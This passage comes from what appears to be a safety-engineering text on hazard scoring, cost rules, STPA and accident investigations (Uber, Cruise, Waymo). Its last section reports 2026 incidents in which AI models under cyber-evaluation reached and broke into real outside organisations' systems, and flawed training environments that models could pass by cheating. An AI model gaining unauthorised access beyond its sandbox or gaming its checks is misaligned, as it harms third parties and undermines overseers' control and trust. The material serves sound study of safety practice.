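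The occurrence scale starts at 1, so even an impossible failure gets a score. If its severity and detection scores are both 10, its RPN is 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, which ranks it above the wrong follow-up date at 64. Teams therefore need to record separately that they have rejected a hazard.

The multiplication itself is disputed. Shebl and colleagues point out that the three scales are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. They cite the argument that multiplying such numbers is meaningless.

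Suppose two failures are equally hard to detect. Failure A scores 2 for severity and 4 for occurrence, while failure B scores 3 for both. The products are 8 and 9, so B comes first. If the team had labelled its five occurrence categories 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 instead of 1 to 5, the categories would be in the same order, but A would score 2 × 5 = 10 and B would still score 9. A would then come first, although neither failure has changed.

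*Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, a study of farm work that did not involve AI, adds two objections. The RPN treats the same number as the same level of danger on all three scales. Its range of 1 to 1,000 also makes it look more precise than the 10-point scores behind it. Multiplying three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different results.

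The effect on priorities can be large. In their study of lung radiotherapy, which did not involve AI, Gilmore and Rowbottom report these scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff treat the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Staff position the patient up to 5 mm off target for one treatment | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |

Treating the wrong patient ranked 31st of 36 failures. A team that worked down the list might never reach it.

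The scores also depend on what people imagine when they read a failure's description. Before the radiotherapy team met, its members' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of the first 34 failures. Some pictured a severe but unlikely version of an error, and others a milder and more common one. Scoring occurrence at 8 instead of 2 quadruples the RPN if the other scores stay the same. After the study, the researchers rescored "the doctor outlines the tumour incorrectly" for a subtler version of the error, which was less severe but more common and harder to detect. The RPN doubled from 120 to 240.

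Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer a three-digit code that puts severity first. They subtract 1 from each score, so treating the wrong patient becomes 911. Only four of the top ten failures under this code were also in the top ten by RPN.

The code avoids multiplication and keeps severe failures near the top, but it can give severity too much weight. A failure coded 900 ranks above one coded 899, even though the second is almost as severe and has the highest possible ratings for frequency and difficulty of detection. The researchers recommend reviewing every failure for possible improvements, so the exact ranking matters less. Such a review is practical for 36 failures but much harder for several hundred.

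### Comparing the cost with the expected loss

A team that can put rough figures on a loss can skip the scores and compare the expected harm with the cost of preventing it. The team should adopt a measure when:

p × L × e > C

Here p is the probability of the loss in a given period, L is the size of the loss in money, e is the share of the expected loss that the measure prevents, and C is the cost of the measure over the same period. Dividing both sides by L × e gives the probability above which the measure is worthwhile:

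p > C / (L × e)

Suppose an injury would cost $2 million, and a measure that costs $10,000 a year would prevent it completely. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of the injury is above 0.5% a year (10,000 / 2,000,000). If one analyst estimates the probability at 1% and another at 20%, both should support the measure without having to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates are above 0.5%.

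A less effective measure is justified only at a higher probability. The threshold rises to 1% if the measure prevents half the expected loss, and to 5% if it prevents a tenth.

The clinic in the sample entry could use the rule without a precise estimate. In its audit, 4% of patients mentioned a new allergy, which would be 800 patients a year. If one note in 12 omits the allergy, about 67 patients a year have an incomplete record. A $10,000 measure that prevents every omission would be worthwhile if the annual probability of a $2 million injury were at least 0.5%, or about one chance in 13,000 for each of those patients. The omission rate is very uncertain because it is based on one omission, but even if the true rate were a tenth as high, the measure would be worthwhile at about one chance in 1,300 per patient. Doctors who can't agree on the exact risk might still agree that it is higher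 than one in 1,300.

C should include the time the measure takes. If the confirmation screen adds five seconds to each of 20,000 notes, clinicians spend about 28 hours a year on it. At $200 an hour, that adds about $5,600 to the price of the software.

An investigation may be worthwhile when estimates of a hazard's probability fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the team considers probabilities of 0.1% and 3% equally likely. The average is 1.55%, so with no further evidence the team should buy the $10,000 measure. A study would change that decision only if it showed that the true probability was 0.1%, in which case the measure would prevent only $2,000 of expected loss. The study has an even chance of saving the team $8,000, so the team should pay at most $4,000 for it.

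### Where the cost rule fails

The rule works best for losses that an organisation can absorb and repair. A clinic that compares average costs will probably be better off over many years, but that average doesn't help a patient who has died or a clinic that has gone bankrupt. Any figure for L is also open to dispute when the loss is a death. For severe and irreversible harm, a team should treat a probability above the threshold as a reason to adopt a measure, but should not refuse one only because the probability is below it.

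The rule can also unfairly favor those who pay for a measure when other people bear the harm. Suppose a measure costs the clinic $10,000, and the injured patient loses $2 million but the clinic expects to pay only $100,000 in compensation. If the clinic counts only its own loss, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 10%. At a probability of 5%, it would refuse the measure even though it saves patients an expected $100,000. The clinic should count the whole loss and ask patients what they consider acceptable, since they did not choose the measure or the risk.

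Another mistake is to apply the rule to each hazard separately when one measure reduces several. Three hazards that each have a 0.2% chance of causing a $2 million loss have expected losses of $4,000 each. None of them alone justifies a $10,000 measure, but a measure that prevents all three reduces expected losses by $12,000. Teams should therefore group hazards by the measures that would reduce them before rejecting any measure as too expensive.

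A favourable calculation doesn't excuse a company from a measure that the law requires. The UK principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, puts the burden on the developer to justify leaving a measure out. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that an ALARP argument should show that developers have implemented every reasonably practicable control, taking account of technical effort, benefit and cost. Placing the burden on developers is a useful default where managers have reasons not to look for problems, because they could otherwise avoid a measure by choosing a low estimate of p.

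### Writing a constraint for every hazard

STPA avoids screening hazards at this stage by turning every hazard into a *constraint*, a condition the system must meet to prevent that hazard. For example, the hazard "the signed record lacks an allergy that the patient reported" becomes the constraint "the signed record must include every allergy that the patient reported".

Writing a constraint takes little effort, but enforcing it may be expensive. The clinic still has to choose between redesigning the signing screen and adding a line to the training manual, and its view of how realistic the hazard is will affect that choice. The constraint still helps because the team now compares specific measures, and it stays on record even if the clinic can't afford to enforce it yet.

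Sometimes a measure is so cheap that the team doesn't need to settle whether the hazard is realistic. In one loss scenario for the scribe, a blank allergy line looked the same as "none known". Suppose the vendor could make the line read "not recorded" for $500. Even if this prevented only a fifth of the expected loss from a $2 million injury, it would be worthwhile if the probability of the injury were above 0.125%. An hour of six people's time spent arguing about the hazard could easily cost more than the change.

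Such changes usually take the least money and work before launch. Once a system is in use, someone may have to retest it and retrain staff, and a clinic can't rewrite its vendor's software. Some changes also add work to every visit. An inexpensive design change can end a dispute about whether a hazard is realistic, but the team first has to count the work it requires as well as its price.

### Turning hazards into requirements for a mammography robot

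Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined screening with STPA in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays, because staff can't hold them in position without being exposed to radiation. The robot is a research prototype, so the analysis shows how hazards become requirements but not whether doing so prevents injuries.

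The team first held workshops and meetings with radiographers, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries, and drew a diagram of the whole procedure. They then applied Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a relative of HAZOP. In SHARD, analysts consider what would happen at each step if the robot failed to act, acted without a valid trigger, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They propose a design change if a deviation is plausible and potentially hazardous, and existing safeguards are insufficient.

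For example, the arms might start to move before the patient is ready. The researchers rated this hazard "High" and recommended that the motors stay disabled until the patient is ready, the robot has a valid reading of her posture, and the operator has agreed.

They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, such as taking the X-ray before the patient is stable. The two analyses led them to add constraints to all 19 of their original requirements and write eight new ones. Three of the changes were:

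| What could go wrong | Original requirement | Added constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The radiographer takes the X-ray too early | Maintain the patient's posture and report deviations | The X-ray stays locked until her posture is stable, the arms are still and she is ready |
| The robot misses a request to stop | Stop immediately on request | Stop requests use a separate high-priority channel that doesn't depend on the screen |
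| The patient moves after the robot has measured her | Adapt to the patient's body | The robot measures her again before it moves |

The X-ray lock shows that a design change can make a dispute unnecessary. The team doesn't have to estimate how often a hurried radiographer will press the button too early, because the button won't work. But the lock depends on the sensors, and if they register a moving patient as still, it will open at the wrong time. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards rely on accurate sensing and good integration, and they plan further tests.

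The lock could also cause harm. A patient with muscle spasms might repeatedly fail the stability check, and the robot would hold her in an uncomfortable position for longer. The requirements include checks on patients' wellbeing and let patients stop the session, but only tests with patients can show whether these measures are enough.

The ratings partly combine severity with realism. The researchers define "High" as a direct or credible path to harm, unsafe motion or similar danger, and they give no separate likelihood score. A lower rating could therefore mean milder harm or a less direct path to it. The ratings did not determine which problems the researchers addressed, since they made a design recommendation even for a slow start-up, which they rated an "Annoyance". In this respect the analysis is closer to STPA practice than to strict screening.

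Some of the new requirements are also incomplete. One includes a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient changes position but doesn't specify its length. By contrast, Khlaaf gives an example for automated cars that engineers could test as written. The car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user who is travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. MammoBot's developers will need to set a specific duration, probably based on how long patients take to settle.

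### When the list is too long to treat

The mammography team had one procedure with eight main stages. Analysts can produce a much longer list of hazards for an ordinary software product if they include every kind of loss. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to apply a modified version of STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

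They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision. The resulting harms ranged from minor and far-fetched to worth addressing.

For each hazard they examined, Hong and colleagues looked for *controllers*, meaning technical or human safeguards that could:

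- prevent the hazard;
- make it less likely;
- make it less likely to cause a loss;
- limit the loss.

The language model helped them find 10 to 15 designs per hazard. They explored designs for only three hazards: weak personalisation, no central dashboard for monitoring the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent. After assessing risks and costs, they adopted, changed or merged several designs.

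They chose three hazards because they were illustrating a method, but the selection shows what can happen without an explicit decision on every entry. Weak personalisation got new safeguards, but the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions did not. Such a recommendation could send a hiker into a storm, and they cite this hazard as one they would not have anticipated without the analysis. Each of the other 47 hazards needed at least a provisional outcome, and "investigate" would have been reasonable for dangerous trail conditions.

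Treating all 50 the same way would have produced 500 to 750 possible designs. At ten minutes each, people would have needed 83 to 125 hours to assess them.

Some of these hazards also become ordinary product features when analysts turn them into constraints. For example, "The system does not personalise recommendations effectively" becomes a requirement to personalise them. One suggested solution, letting users connect their social media or fitness accounts, could create new privacy hazards. A team with limited time should probably separate such entries from hazards that could injure someone.

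The method was more useful when Hong and colleagues analysed their own safeguards. Their first monitoring plan included a dashboard but didn't ensure that anyone would look at it regularly, or keep looking after many false alarms. So they proposed automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a designated person to check in with the operator every month. Asking whether anyone will look regularly and keep looking would also improve a log entry marked "monitor".

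### Whether ratings determine what gets fixed

Few published studies follow a hazard from a realism rating to the measure an organisation adopted. Stefanakos and colleagues trace each requirement to SHARD, STPA or both, but their requirement tables don't show which hazard ratings led to which changes. Hong and colleagues mention assessing risks and costs but give no ratings. Gilmore and Rowbottom focused on ranking failures rather than fixing them. They identified the lack of a second doctor's review of tumour outlines as a key weakness and expected such reviews to reduce errors, but don't report whether the centre introduced them.

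The closest example comes from radiotherapy rather than AI. After 68 reports of the same problem at the German hospital that Kornek and colleagues studied, the team raised one frequency rating and the hospital improved its procedures. However, the reports could have prompted those improvements even without the new rating.

The effect of a rating probably depends on how a team uses it. Gilmore and Rowbottom found that some groups concentrated on the top 5% of failures while others considered all of them. If a team applies a strict cut-off, lowering one occurrence score from 4 to 1 can decide whether it considers a failure at all, but if it considers every failure, the same change might affect only the order of work.

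Researchers could test whether hazard scores cause teams to add safeguards by checking whether failures just above a cut-off receive more new safeguards than failures just below it. The same method could test whether opioid risk scores cause refusals. The hazard logs would need to record when the team entered each score, because a team could decide against a safeguard and then lower the score to justify that decision.

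## What accidents show about hazards left out

Dates in a hazard log matter even more after an accident, when investigators want to know what analysts had decided beforehand. Three different failures can look alike at that point, because in each one the hazard was real and no safeguard stopped it.

Suppose a drug injures a patient because her record lacked an allergy she had reported. The clinic's staff may never have thought of this hazard. They may have thought of it and rejected it, believing that clinicians check every draft. Or they may have accepted it and added a confirmation screen that everyone clicked through. The injury is the same each time, but the clinic would need to fix different things:

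| Failure | What earlier records would show | What needs to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: nobody identified the hazard | No trace of it in the hazard log, tests or training | The search for hazards |
| Dismissed: someone identified it and judged it unrealistic | A rejected entry, or notes of a discussion | The evidence required for a rejection |
| Poorly mitigated: people accepted it, but the safeguard failed | An entry with a measure and an owner | The choice and testing of safeguards |

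A hazard's absence from the record doesn't prove that everyone missed it, since someone may have dismissed it in a conversation. An organisation can also fail in more than one way at once, as when the people who train staff may know about a hazard that the software designers have never considered.

### Hindsight bias and a fair test

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff, who also led the fault tree study, published the original experiment in 1975. Participants read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell some participants how the war ended. He told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, but named a different outcome to each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each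 outcome had been.

People who had been told an outcome generally gave it a higher probability than people who had been told nothing. The groups had all read the same account, which could not have pointed to all of these incompatible outcomes. Participants who tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still showed the bias, so an investigator cannot remove it just by deciding to be fair.

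A better approach is to ask what a competent analyst could have known on the day. In practice, an investigator could:

1. **Choose a decision and its date.** The relevant day is usually when someone released the software or removed a safeguard, which may be months before the accident.
2. **Use only what was available then.** This includes anything the analyst could have learned by asking colleagues or running an affordable test.
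3. **Judge the hazard separately from the exact chain.** An analyst can foresee that a car might hit a pedestrian without foreseeing every step of a particular crash.
4. **Count the warnings that came to nothing.** If staff handled 200 similar alerts in a month and one preceded an accident, their decision to ignore that one is easier to understand.
5. **Ask people who don't know the outcome.** They should also see files from similar projects that had no accident.

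The last step is rarely possible for famous accidents, but investigators can follow the other four.

### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the software in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

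The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It then predicted where each one would go, partly by assigning it a *goal*, such as continuing along the lane for a car. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's movements that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Uber's self-driving software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to then hold back braking for one second because its engineers worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

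Uber chose a design that relied on the operator to intervene. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and the NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause. The decision to rely on her attention still belongs in the safety analysis.

Uber had plenty of evidence beforehand that people cross the road outside crosswalks. It trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Operators told investigators they met such pedestrians on public roads, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times.

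The company's training shows that it expected operators to deal with these pedestrians, so the company as a whole did not miss the hazard, and "poorly mitigated" is the best-supported verdict. It is less clear whether the software team missed it, because NTSB explains what the software lacked but not why the designers left it out. They may have overlooked the situation, thought that tracking would be enough, or planned to add the missing goal later.

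A formal safety analysis might have answered that question. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff, but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager. The NTSB writes that pedestrians crossing midblock "should be an anticipated safety risk", but that doesn't show that anyone at Uber had written the risk down.

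The same accident involved a second hazard, an operator who stops watching the road. Uber prohibited phone use, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars. During the same period, it removed other protection:

- It reduced the crew from two people to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events and so that it could run more cars.
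- It switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere.

Each decision had a reason, but together the decisions left one person's attention as almost the only protection against a pedestrian whom the software misjudged. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

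Hindsight bias is a weak defence for leaving these hazards out. The day before the crash, an analyst could have read how the software assigned goals, looked at the training course and asked a few operators what they saw on the road. It would have been harder to predict that the label would keep changing, but a test with someone pushing a bicycle across a closed road might have revealed it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian anywhere, and so that relabeling an object no longer erased its history. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car and set up a safety department. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash. But the engineers already knew how this crash had happened, so the simulation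 is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

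The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. These errors led the car to continue when it should have made an emergency stop.

The design seems to have depended on the assumption that the car would have enough information about a collision to choose correctly between stopping and moving. This is an inference from what went wrong, since Exponent's findings describe errors rather than the designers' beliefs.

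The hazard is that the taxi moves while a person is caught underneath. This could happen without the first vehicle, since a cyclist could fall or the taxi could knock someone down by itself. An analyst in 2022 might have rejected the full chain of events as far-fetched. But an analyst using STPA could have reached the hazard by asking when it would be unsafe for the taxi to move after a collision.

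Most public warnings before the accident were about other problems. Smart Cities Dive mentions complaints, almost from the start of service in summer 2022, about stranded cars, erratic behaviour and interference with emergency vehicles, none of which is evidence that a car might drag someone. Complaints about stranded cars could even encourage a company to program its cars to keep moving rather than stop, although any influence on Cruise is speculation.

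Exponent's findings fit all three kinds of failure. Cruise's analysts could have missed the possibility of a person under the car, dismissed it, or relied on sensors that turned out to be inadequate. Only their hazard analysis from before the accident could show which of these happened. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the published investigation as a 109-page law firm report that concentrates on regulatory compliance and possible culpability, with much of it about "who said what to whom, when" (Koopman, 2024). The technical analysis is a separate, redacted 86-page document. The Cruise case should stay unclassified on this evidence.

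The clearest change in mitigation came from a regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. That omission also matters for hazard analysis, because an account that ended at the first impact would have described a fairly ordinary collision and given analysts at other companies no reason to check what their own cars do after an impact.

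### Waymo and the school buses, 2025

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the cause to the US vehicle safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The cars were designed to stop for a loading school bus, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move on.

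Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first case, and decided on a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the problem and no collisions.

Waymo had clearly identified the general hazard before August, since it had designed its cars to stop. The safeguard failed when another rule overrode it. Waymo did not say in its account whether anyone had considered a conflict between the two rules before the release.

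On 19 August, a competent analyst could have found that conflict from the design by listing every feature that makes a stopped car move again and asking whether each should apply beside a loading school bus. She would have needed tests in which a bus stayed stopped for a realistic time to learn that the new predictions would cause the conflict so often. A summer without incidents would have been weak evidence of safety, because few school buses run then.

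The recall report may not cover every cause. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations by Waymo cars "since May 2025", according to Education Week (2026). If any of them happened before the August release, they had another cause, but the district may only have begun counting in May.

The problem also continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin school district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the software. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the update. That explanation no longer applied by January, when the district's count had reached 24, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

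The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief says in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo believed that its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The two sides disagreed about how much risk was acceptable while the hazard continued, which a comparison with human drivers does not settle. Neither side claimed that the hazard couldn't occur.

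A later incident shows why the first repair was incomplete. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be fair.

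The November update could not have prevented this error because it addressed a different chain of events leading to the same hazard. On the current evidence, the case counts as poorly mitigated, though the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### AI agents that reached real systems, 2026

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems by giving them invented targets. The tests are supposed to be harmless because the model should not be able to reach anything real. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had reached real outside organisations during these tests.

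Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the model did have access, and neither company knew.

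OpenAI reports that Irregular also ran tests of OpenAI's models that were "intended to be isolated from the internet" but were not. Two developers relied on the same partner, so their safeguards were not independent.

"Poorly mitigated" fits Anthropic's incidents best, because a company that tries to isolate a test has already accepted that the test could do harm. The hazard was also somewhat underestimated. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

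Anthropic had test transcripts that could have revealed the problem, but it generally reviewed only a sample of them. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six runs. Even a 10% sample would more likely than not have missed all six. When Anthropic finally searched the transcripts for internet access, it found all three incidents by the next day.

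Anthropic began that search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. This timing supports an objection from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

We can see what was missing in April without knowing the outcome. Before the first run, an engineer could have checked from inside the test environment whether it was really sealed. That check takes little effort compared with the consequences of being wrong, and Anthropic now expects it before every evaluation.

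OpenAI came closer to dismissing the hazard. The company said its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

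The record includes the staff's decision but not their reasoning, so it is unclear whether they thought harm to outsiders was impossible or merely unlikely. They also may not have known what the other team had seen.

OpenAI says that some signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That is partly fair, because judging the June decision would require knowing how many similar alerts the staff had handled and how those turned out. But anyone who sees a confirmed case of unauthorised internet access can immediately conclude that the claim of isolation is false, without knowing what happened in July.

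The clearest false dismissals in these disclosures concern a related problem, flaws in the environments Anthropic uses to train models. Anthropic's automated monitors had flagged flaws in some environments, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents but has not shown this. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

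Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). By the end of August, it described them as both. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A team that accepted the July explanation and stopped investigating would have repaired the test environment without addressing the models' behaviour.

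Some of the new measures are simple. Anthropic asks its partners to monitor tests as they run and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the environment, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

### Warning signs in more than one case

Three signs appear in several of the cases, although the Cruise record is too thin to show any of them:

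| Sign | Uber | Waymo | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection depends heavily on one safeguard that nobody checks properly | The operator's attention | Not established | The test environment's configuration |
| Someone has already seen the assumption fail | Operators met pedestrians away from crosswalks, and supervisors caught operators using phones | The Austin district reported violations after the update | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access |
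| A change has outdated an earlier judgement | Uber removed the second operator | The August release changed the cars' predictions | Models became more capable |

These cases are on record because something went wrong, so they are limited evidence that the signs predict accidents. Driving and AI companies change their software constantly, usually without an accident. If nine in ten projects have had a recent change, finding a recent change in three out of four accidents is no evidence that the changes caused them. Researchers would have to look for the same signs in similar projects that had no accident, but hazards that analysts rightly dismissed rarely leave a public record.

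Even without that comparison, an observation that contradicts an assumption is useful because it is direct evidence that the assumption is wrong. But getting it to the person who made the judgement can be hard. Uber's operators knew about the pedestrians, but the software did not assign them a goal. An analyst can make this easier by writing the assumption behind each dismissal or safeguard as one plain sentence, naming the people who would be the first to see it fail, and asking them whether it holds. For "clinicians check every draft", those people might be the nurses and pharmacists who work from the signed notes.
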